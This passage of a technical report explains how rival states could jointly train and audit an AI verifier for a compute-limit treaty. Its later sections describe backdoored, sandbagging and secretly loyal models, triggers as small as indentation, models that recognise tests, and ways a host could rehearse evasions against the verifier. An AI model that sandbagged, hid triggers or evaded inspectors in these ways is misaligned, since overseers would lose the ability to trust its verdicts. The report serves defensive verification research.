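| A body set up by the treaty | 5% for both kinds of outside body together | 26% |
| An existing outside body | | 21% |

An agreement between the United States and China would be bilateral, and the parties to bilateral agreements have nearly always inspected each other. Outside institutions account for only 21% of the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, in which one party questions another's compliance. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters in adversarial cases. Thirteen is a small number, though, and the figures cover only who inspected, not who made the equipment.

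A neutral builder would also need the skill to produce a strong model. Otherwise it would have to start from weights made by one of the rival states or by a company there, and the problem of the inherited model would return. Both sides would have to protect the builder from bribery and infiltration. Harack and colleagues call the general difficulty "Who watches the watchers?" and leave it unsolved. They take no position on whether AI agreements need an international institution, but they consider institutions most useful when three or more states are involved.

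A third party may be more useful as a participant than as the sole builder. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors from neutral states might get more access to private code and data than a rival would. A neutral participant could run the data centre, referee disputes over labels and vetoes, and contribute a third secret number to the random draw. The seed would then be unpredictable if at least one of the three was honest and none could force a redraw. The two rivals would still have to do most of the work and accept the starting weights, but neither would have to trust the third party with the whole verifier.

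## Repeating the training run to check the weights

Even after the two sides agree on the verifier's code, data and random numbers, one of them could cheat during training by adding a few undeclared examples or editing the weights by hand. The most direct check is for each side to train the model on its own machines, using the frozen code, the data in the agreed order and the joint seed. Each side then hashes its finished weights, and the two compare hashes. If the hashes match, both sides have the same weights, bit for bit, and neither had to trust the other's computers.

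Repeating the training run suits a jointly built verifier because the verifier contains neither side's secrets. To check a rival's own model this way, a state would have to see the rival's code and data. An alternative is a cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed program. But Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. At that rate, the proof for a three-day training run would take about 80 years on the same machines. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore relies on repeated computation for now and would replace it with proofs if they become practical.

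### Why two honest runs differ

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest after every operation. The order of an addition can therefore change its result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three 16-bit numbers, 65504, −65504 and 1:

(65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

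In the second line, −65504 + 1 rounds back to −65504 instead of giving −65503, because 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart.

Training consists mostly of sums with many terms, and different chips add the terms in different orders. Badash and colleagues worked out how two generations of NVIDIA chips multiply small blocks of numbers. Given 16 products, the older generation, Ampere, adds eight to the running total and then the other eight, while the newer Hopper adds all 16 at once.

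*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Gensyn, lists several further differences caused by software. A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition, so the chip rounds once instead of twice. Apple's chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different random sequences from the same seed. Common data-loading programs change the order of the examples when the number of machines changes.

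Even a single chip can give different results when it repeats the same computation. Some programs let the chip's parallel circuits add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a leading Chinese model, says this is a frequent cause of unrepeatable training.

These differences grow because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of chip were identical, but the differences between runs on different types grew steadily. The resulting models can be equally accurate overall, but their hashes differ. Two honest states using different types of chip would therefore fail the check every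 time, and if they learned to ignore mismatches, a state that cheated could also blame its mismatch on rounding.

### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

One remedy is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. Arun and colleagues, also at Gensyn, wrote a software library called RepOps that does this. It calculates many entries of a matrix at once but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. The fixed order leaves some of the chip's circuits idle, so training takes longer.

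| Training task | Chips | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | One A100 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | One A100 | 1.7 times |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | One T4, a smaller chip | 4.7 times |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion weights | One A100 | 2.3 times |
| OPEN-1B, 1.6 billion weights | 48 H100s | 5.2 times |

The first four results come from Arun and colleagues, who worked with single chips and 32-bit numbers. Donaghy and colleagues extended the method to the many chips that a large model needs, and used it to train OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens in about 28 days. They turned the data into one numbered stream, so the same examples go into the same step however many chips share the work. They also fixed the order in which machines combine their results, and made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the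 sequence. Two states with very different data centres could follow the same rules and expect the same weights.

Gensyn published a hash for every training step, a full checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) every 100 steps, and a program that can replay any single step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip or an Apple chip. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and each time the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint and confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

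The 5.2-fold figure somewhat understates the slowdown, because OPEN-1B used fast 8-bit arithmetic for most of its multiplications while the ordinary software used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, the reproducible version was almost nine times slower. Calculating the hashes, which the table leaves out, took another 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of that time.

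Making training repeatable adds much less overhead if both sides use the same type of chip and the same software. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic programs for training and running a very large model with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted them for debugging and consistent behaviour, which do not require different makers' chips to produce identical results. Two states could use this approach, but both would then depend on one chip maker and one set of programs.

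### Copying or imitating the other side's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let each side keep its own chips and had them share rounding decisions instead. The first side trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the first side records which way it rounded, and the second side does the same. This gave identical weights on every pairing of the three chip types, both for an image model with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the first side and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the second. For GPT-2, the records were about 20 megabytes per step, although the second side needed only about 20 corrections from them.

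The first side chooses how to round, which is a weakness for a treaty. Twenty close rounding decisions allow 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different models, and a dishonest side could pick the one it preferred. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because it would still have to use the agreed data and settings, but they do not establish what it could achieve.

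The second side could also imitate the first side's chip in software. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Its results matched those of the real chips exactly on 100,000 random blocks. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, or roughly 3 billion operations per second. At that speed, repeating the training of a model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would take about a million years. Badash and colleagues also have not yet built their simulator into a complete model. For now, imitation is useful only for checking individual operations.

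### Finding the first step that differs

When two hashes differ, the method in *Verde* finds which side went wrong without a third full training run. The referee may have to check only one operation.

During training, each side saves checkpoints at agreed points, say 20. If the final hashes differ, both sides send the hashes of their checkpoints to a referee, who finds the first one that doesn't match. Both sides then repeat only the stretch between that checkpoint and the one before it, again with 20 checkpoints, and continue until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. Altogether they repeat less than 6% of the run. For a model with 8 billion weights, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. Using 100 checkpoints at each stage cuts the repeated work to about 1% but needs a few terabytes of storage.

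Next, each side lists the hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where the two sides had the same inputs but got different outputs, then redoes only that calculation. This may need only a few dozen megabytes of memory, so a neutral state could do it on an ordinary computer with both sides watching. The parties can then correct the step and continue, even if they never agree on whether the cause was fraud or a faulty chip.

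The method works if at least one side is honest. If both conspire to report the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. A company that hires two suppliers has to worry about this, but rival states have little reason to conspire.

Checking a few steps at random would take less computation than repeating them all, but it gives weak protection. OPEN-1B's training took 80,957 steps. A cheat who edits the weights directly needs only one step to do it, and an inspector who replayed 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of checking that one. Donaghy and colleagues suggest that many volunteers each check some of the steps until they have covered the whole run. A state with its own data centre could repeat the whole run itself.

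### Accepting a near match

Older methods avoid the need to repeat training exactly by accepting small differences. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints, and the checker repeats selected stretches of training and accepts each one if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data tests for signs that each checkpoint has memorized the examples the trainer claims to have just used. A dishonest trainer can exploit any tolerance these checks allow.

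In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much tampering goes undetected. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and picked 100 test cases where it gave the right answer but had almost chosen another. A simulated cheat then slightly altered each training update to push the model towards the wrong answer as strongly as the check would permit.

| Check | Share of answers changed |
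|---|---|
| No check | 86% |
| Signs of remembering recent data | 86% |
| Comparing behaviour with six honest copies | 64% |
| Distance between weights, after every step | 0% |
| Distance between weights, after every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| Difference between gradients, at either interval | 0% |

Su and colleagues devised the last check themselves. It compares gradients, the lists of numbers that a training step uses to calculate how to change the weights. They first measured how far gradients differ between honest runs on ten types of chip, then rejected any difference beyond that range. Honest training failed the check in less than 0.5% of steps. When a committee of five rechecked 5% of a long run, total computation rose by 14.3%.

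These results are encouraging, but they come from fine-tuning, which changed only about 25 million of the language model's 4 billion weights. The check is also not designed to catch tampering that stays within the permitted range. It deters cheating partly through a deposit that a dishonest trainer would lose, but a state might consider that a small price for hiding a forbidden programme.

The attack is relevant to treaties because it targets nearly undecided cases, and a host that disguises its training well will produce records that are hard to judge. Ordinary tests barely reveal the tampering. In a separate trial on an image model, all ten manipulations succeeded, while accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. Requiring the weights to match exactly leaves no tolerance for a cheat to exploit, so it is probably worth the extra computation when the weights will be used to judge whether a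 rival has broken a treaty.

### Repeating a verdict instead of a training run

Much of the recent progress concerns inference (running a finished model) and does not automatically apply to training. Training also calculates gradients by working backwards through the network, and common programs for this step still add numbers in an unpredictable order.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that a checker can exactly reproduce the results of ordinary inference software on the same type of chip if it knows the weights, the software versions, how the chips share the work and how many requests they process at once. The only exceptions came from certain programs for compressed weights. Cankaya also wrote a simulator that runs on ordinary processors and correctly predicted every bit of the intermediate results tested from four types of NVIDIA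 chip. The paper did not cover training.

Small oversights can prevent an exact repeat. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a second run of the same model matched the first at only 30% of positions, even with the software's deterministic mode switched on. One NVIDIA routine caused the mismatch, and disabling that routine made every position match. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many settings to record, including the order of earlier requests, and warns that recording all of them may still not produce an identical result.

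Exact inference has been getting faster. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that an earlier fixed-order method reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. *Detent* (2026) reports nearly normal speed by controlling how the software selects its routines. When an exact repeat isn't possible, *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether rounding alone could explain the differences.

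Exact inference would help the two sides check the machine in the inspection room. Before the host's files go in, the two sides could run test records on the machine and compare a hash of the model's internal numbers with the hash from their own copies of the model. A match would show that the machine used the agreed weights for those records. It would not rule out a second, hidden set of weights, so the parties would still have to inspect the machine's memory.

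### What a repeat would cost

At six operations per weight for each token, the cost is easy to estimate. Suppose a state has about a thousand H100 chips and uses them at 40% of their peak speed, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. For 8 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, the calculation is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² operations,

which takes 240,000 seconds, or about 3 days.

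| Training run | Operations | At ordinary speed | At 5.2 times the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 30 billion weights on 1 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 7.5 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Training 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²² | 3 days | 14 days |
| Training 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 78 days | 13 months |

If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the 3-day run costs about $130,000 and the 78-day run about $3.8 million. Even five times as much would be a small expense for a major power. The largest run would use less than 3% of the computation that the example treaty allows. Time could be a bigger problem, since a verifier whose training takes 13 months to repeat may be out of date by the time the hashes arrive. Using more chips or agreeing on one type of chip would shorten the wait.

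If the two sides only fine-tune an existing model, they can repeat the fine-tuning in under an hour, but that would not reveal a backdoor already in the model's weights.

### What a match proves

A match shows that the agreed inputs and arithmetic produce these weights. This rules out undeclared data and secret edits during the run, but not poisoned documents or rigged random numbers in the agreed inputs, because those would affect both runs in the same way.

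The tools could also have been tampered with. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns readable source code into a program a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program. It also added both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, and the altered compiler would still add them to every new version. Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong.

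David A. Wheeler later developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. The second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit if that compiler came from its source code. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

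In training, the libraries and chips correspond to the compiler. If both sides use the same library and it secretly alters the weights, their hashes will still match. Gensyn's library, RepOps, is proprietary, so repeating OPEN-1B's steps with it shows that it gives the same results on different machines, but shows little about what else it might do. Following Wheeler's approach, the two sides would agree on a written description of the arithmetic, including the order of every sum, and each would write its own software for its own chips. A hidden alteration would then have to be in both versions to go undetected.

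After a matching training run, the two sides still have to check the training data, which is far harder to read through than the source code left after a successful double compilation. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 11,000 years to read 2 trillion tokens. Earlier models may also have helped to choose the data. Most of OPEN-1B's text came from web collections that other projects had filtered with trained classifiers, and the two sides cannot tell from a hash of the collection whether a classifier favoured pages that someone had planted.

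Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, compares exact retraining with "reproducible builds", in which anyone can recompile published source code and get an identical program. Several free-software projects already work this way, because published source code offers little protection if the computer that compiled it was compromised. Hatta notes that publishing every ingredient of an AI model still does not guarantee that retraining will produce identical weights.

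### Models open enough to retrain

Most open-weight models, including Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, do not come with everything needed to retrain them. Models labelled "open source" may not either. Hatta explains that under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer may withhold the training data if it describes the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

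Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as model families that publish their weights, data and training recipe. Anyone with enough chips could retrain these models, but would get slightly different weights because the developers did not fix the order of the arithmetic. Repeating the training run therefore cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

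OPEN-1B is the first language model whose training outsiders can replay bit for bit on different hardware, but no outside group appears to have published a complete replay since its release in September 2026. Researchers have exactly repeated whole training runs for smaller models. Besides the work of Srivastava and colleagues, Hatta cites a project that reproduced six open-source models and one commercial one.

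OPEN-1B is far too weak to serve as a verifier. It scores 25.9% on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing would give 25%. It was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model, partly because reproducible training was slow.

The two sides could instead discard the weights of a stronger open model and use its data and code to train a new model from scratch, with random numbers they generate jointly and arithmetic that both can repeat. No backdoor in the original weights could carry over, and each side could check the whole history of the new ones. But both sides would still be exposed to any poisoned text in the training data, which contains trillions of words, mostly from public sources.

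## What each side may examine before the verifier is used

A matching training run shows both sides that the weights came from the agreed inputs. Each side still has to examine the finished model to find out whether those inputs contained a trap.

Outside auditors of commercial AI can usually only ask the model questions, because companies keep their weights private. A jointly built verifier contains neither side's secrets, so the two states could give each other much more access to it. If they build it from a company's private model, though, the company may insist on its usual restrictions.

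Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort access into four grades, from black-box (queries only) to white-box (the full weights). In between, a grey-box examiner sees some of the model's internals, such as its activations, the numbers the network's units produce as they process an input. With "de facto white-box" access, an examiner can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. A treaty would also have to settle whether each side may train a copy of the verifier and whether it may read the training data, since these reveal different things.

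| Access | What the host could find | What the inspector could find |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Verdicts that change when a secret appears in a log, and false alarms on honest logs | Planted violations that the verifier clears |
| Internal activations | Signs that the model reacts to a secret even when the verdict stays the same | Signs that the model recognised a violation and still answered "compliant" |
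| Full weights | Unexplained differences from the starting model | The same, plus small changes to a log that would flip the verdict |
| Fine-tuning a copy | Whether a little training brings out a reaction to a secret | Whether a little training brings out a hidden skill at spotting violations |
| Training data and logs | Examples that pair a secret with an alarm | Examples that pair a mark with a clearance, and disguises missing from the data |

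### Planted violations and marked secrets

The inspector's basic test is to give the verifier records of violations and count how many it clears. For the compute-limit treaty, the inspector could write logs in which the host has split forbidden runs into linked jobs, described them as routine testing or spread them over several data centres. The test also needs accurate logs of permitted runs, because a model that always answered "violation" would catch every planted case.

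The host runs the verifier on two versions of an honest log that differ only in one marked secret, and checks whether the verdict changes. It has to choose the replacement secret carefully because some replacements should change the verdict. For example, if the host's secret training method halves the computation a run needs, replacing it with a well-known one might push the run over the limit.

Neither side can rely on the other's test. A verifier could catch every violation the inspector plants and still leak the host's secrets through false alarms. It could also pass all of the host's paired tests while clearing any log that carries a certain mark, since its verdict would depend on the mark and not on any secret.

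The host can test the verifier more easily than the inspector can. It can run the paired test on its real logs on its own premises, and before an inspection it can try the exact files it is about to submit. The inspector has never seen those files and has to guess what a violation would look like in them.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the verifier fails on a share p of cases. The chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

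(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 the limit is 0.1%, and a single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

This works only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the verifier will be used on, but in an inspection the host writes those cases and can make them unlike the tests. Three thousand small variations on one log also provide far less evidence than 3,000 different logs.

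The calculation is almost worthless against a backdoor. Even if the trigger is only 64 bits long, a billion random tests have about a 5 in 10¹¹ chance of including it. After a billion clean tests, the inspector could truthfully report a failure rate below three in a billion on random logs, but the verifier would still clear every log that contained the trigger.

A mathematical proof that covered every possible input would avoid the problem. But according to the post *what progress have we made on automated auditing*, researchers have proved only weak bounds of this kind, and only for toy networks. For a verifier of useful size, the two sides have to search for hidden behaviour. Researchers have measured how well such searches work by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it.

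### What auditors found in 2025

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and three of the four teams that looked for the goal found it. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The training data may have mattered most, because in later experiments with the same hidden goal, tools for reading the network worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour to the data that caused it.

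The auditors did much worse in a second game. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A host's verifier would be sandbagging if it deliberately overlooked violations. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team of the same size had to identify those two. The red team also gave two of the honest models strange habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic, to make them look suspicious.

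| Stage | What the blue team could use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with simpler models | Transcripts and queries | 40 person-hours | Missed one of the two sandbaggers |
| Final game, first phase | The same, plus activations | 160 person-hours | Right about 1 of 5 models |
| Final game, second phase | The same, plus training on up to 16 examples per task | 80 person-hours | Right about 2 of 5 models |

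The blue team would have done better by guessing. After the first phase it wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger that the red team had trained to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so its errors looked honest. The other sandbagger, Oak, did badly at hacking exercises when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces and well when it was indented by two. A host could hide a similar trigger in its logs, and a human reader would probably not notice it.

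Training a copy worked better than anything else the blue team tried. A single correct worked example was enough to bring both sandbaggers up to full performance, and the team's estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis suggests it would have worked there. The same training also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

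If a verifier misses many planted violations, an inspector could use this method to train a copy on one correct verdict and see whether the copy suddenly catches the rest. The method would not expose a verifier that catches every planted violation and fails only on marked logs, because the training would have no visible weakness to repair.

### The 2026 experiments

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built something closer to a treaty cheat. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to serve one politician. If a user already held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behavior and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not.

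They then tried five ways of drawing out the secret by queries alone, such as asking directly or writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Each method got 30 attempts on each model at each level of prior knowledge. All five failed when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and when the auditor knew which kind of conversation set it off. Some methods succeeded when the auditor knew the politician's name, but in at most 17% of attempts. Zero successes in 30 attempts is weak evidence, since by the 3/n rule the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

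An inspector would at least know the name, since a disloyal verifier supplied by the host would presumably serve the host. But knowing it may not help much. When Lamerton and Roger mixed in enough ordinary examples that the harmful ones made up an eighth or less of the training data, even auditors who knew the name succeeded in no more than about 3% of attempts.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the harmful set. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three top-rated conversations did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But even 3% is far more poisoned data than the 250 documents that can backdoor a model.

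Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI one, which let them run far more games. They trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and made four versions for each behaviour using different training methods. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens while it investigated and then had to name ten possible behaviours. It won if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 games per set.

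| What the auditor had | Games won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that got the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that supplied the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushed the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

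The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. The honesty tool hurt results because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to follow false leads. Results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Auditors won only 22.2% of games on average against models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger training against confessing. On those models, auditors did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone.

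One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor. The model gave only praise to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Auditors using ordinary chat rarely found it, and none of the tools for reading activations helped. When a helper made the model write the user's messages, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. With this method, auditors solved 15 of 16 games on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An inspector might likewise have the verifier write imaginary logs and look for odd recurring details. A builder who expected this could train the verifier not to produce them.

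### Reading the network

A query shows only what the model does with one input. Tools that examine the network's internals could in principle reveal a hidden rule before anyone enters the input that triggers it, and these tools improved a good deal during 2026.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into ordinary text. It uses two extra copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

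Anthropic tested the tool on a model with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors that had the tool but not the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools for reading the network. The tool is an advance, but an inspector who used it alone would still miss most hidden motives. The tool's descriptions also contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. In a treaty, each side would want to train its own copy of the tool, because a copy from the other side might leave things out.

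Other researchers have returned to studying single neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. Many had given up on this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual alternative was to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it takes as few neurons as sparse autoencoder units to account for a given behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated ideas at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

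Cammarata gives the most optimistic account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that one model's predictions hardly suffered when they kept only about 8% of the neurons for each token in the parts they tested. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026) tried a similar test on 23 open models and reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

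Even if Cammarata is right, a reader who understands 90% of a verifier's neurons cannot rule out a backdoor in the rest. Finding out what fine-tuning changed is a narrower task and looks more promising. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its starting model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and some of the models studied had planted backdoors. The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025), which also works from the weights of fine-tuned models, stopped up to 100% of attempts to use a backdoor, with false alarms below 1.2%.

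This comparison suits a verifier that the two sides have fine-tuned from an open-weight model, because both would have the weights from before and after the fine-tuning. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the starting model. It may also work less well on a real cheat than on these test models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, and that a behaviour which develops more gradually could be harder to see.

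Identifying the trigger itself is even harder. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reliably recovered triggers from toy models but failed in every realistic setting. An inspector could manage without the trigger, since an unexplained change in the weights is reason enough to reject a verifier. But the inspector learns much less from a search that finds nothing. The red team in the sandbagging game was not allowed to train its models to defeat tools that read activations. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier work had shown such training to be possible, and a state building a dishonest verifier would not be bound by the rule against it.

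### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that the verifier will behave the same way in an inspection. Anthropic used its text descriptions to look for signs that Claude models suspected they were being tested but didn't say so. The signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code, they appeared in 16% of cases, although the model never voiced a suspicion. They appeared in less than 1% of real conversations with users.

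Nobody can check these figures against what a model represents as true, and the tool's output can include fabrications. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the measure is sound.

An honest verifier can suspect that it is being tested without causing harm, but one secretly loyal to the host needs to recognise tests in order to hide that loyalty. The inspector's tests are easier to recognise than the host's, because the inspector has to invent the logs it tests with, while the host can use real ones.

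The inspector could ask the host for some old, harmless logs and copy their style. It could also bring sealed test files to the inspection and mix them with the host's files, so that the verifier reads both under the same conditions. If the model keeps no memory from one file to the next, its verdicts on the inspector's files reveal nothing about the host. The host would still have to allow files into the machine that it had not read. It might accept this if the machine can output only agreed verdicts.

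A dishonest host could respond by marking its real files so that the verifier treats every unmarked file as a test. Such a mark can be as small as Oak's indentation. An ordinary program that rewrites all files in one standard format before the model reads them would remove formatting marks, but not marks in the content itself.

### Freezing the model and keeping the tests secret

Both sides should record the hash of the weights before testing starts. Otherwise, a builder who learned which test had exposed a problem could adjust the model until it passed that test, without fixing the problem. If the parties repair a fault, the weights and their hash change, so the earlier test results no longer apply.

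The two sides also have to agree on where to test the verifier. If each side takes a copy home, it can test in secret for as long as it likes, and the host can use its real logs. But a dishonest host can also use its copy to practice cheating. If they test in a shared room, neither side needs to take a copy away. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for commercial models but consider it unfeasible at present.

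*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests that companies show their most sensitive material on site to a few auditors, who sign strict non-disclosure agreements. A company can sue an auditor who breaks such an agreement, but a state has little hope of enforcing one against a rival's intelligence service. The paper also defines four levels of confidence that an audit can give. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which the paper says is not yet technically feasible.

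A shared room also makes it harder to keep the tests secret. If the builder sees the tests before the freeze, it can train the verifier to pass them. After the freeze it can no longer do that, but the inspector's planted violations would still show a dishonest host which disguises the inspector has thought of. The host has even more to lose, because its test files contain the secrets it wants to protect. The two sides could use the room in turn, each with its own test files, and wipe the machine between turns.

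A side that finds a fault and wants it repaired has to show it to the other side. The inspector can do this easily by handing over one invented log, which the host can run on the same frozen weights. If both use exactly repeatable inference, the host will get the same verdict. The side that ran the test can also publish a hash of its test files beforehand, to show later that it did not invent the case after studying the model's weaknesses.

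The host's evidence of a backdoor may be a real log that contains a secret. The host could look for a harmless substitute that produces the same false alarm, but the backdoor may respond only to the secret. The host can then only reject the verifier without giving a reason, and the inspector cannot tell whether the host found a backdoor or simply wants to avoid inspection.

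## Publishing the weights or withholding them from the inspected side

A host with its own copy of the verifier can run it on secret logs to test for leaks. The host can also use the copy to practice hiding a violation. It disguises the record of a forbidden training run, runs the copy on that record, and changes the disguise until the answer is "compliant". It then saves that version for the inspection, and the inspector never learns of the failed attempts. Exactly repeatable inference lets both sides confirm that the right model is running, but it also assures the host that the real verifier will give the same answer as the copy.

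### The case for each

Publishing the weights lets outside researchers, as well as both sides, search for backdoors and ordinary faults. Cryptographers similarly assume that the opponent knows how a system works, because design secrets tend to get out. A verifier's weights would be especially hard to keep from the host, since the machine running them is probably in the host's building. If the host has repeated the training run to check for undeclared changes, it already has the weights.

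Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its users still keep a key secret, but a published verifier has no key. The inspected side knows everything that will determine the verdict and also writes the record the verifier reads. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models would let adversaries prepare deceptive inputs offline. The inspector then gets one chance to catch the deception. The maker of a spam filter hears from users about the messages it missed, but nobody outside the inspected side ever reads the record of a violation that a treaty verifier has cleared.

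| Who can study the weights | How the host can check for leaks | How the host can rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any test it likes, plus outsiders' findings | On an exact copy, without limit |
| The two sides only | Any test it likes | On an exact copy, without limit |
| Both sides, but only in a shared room | Tests during its turns in the room | On the real model during its turns, and on similar models at home |
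| The inspector only | Not at all, so it relies on the output limit | On similar models |

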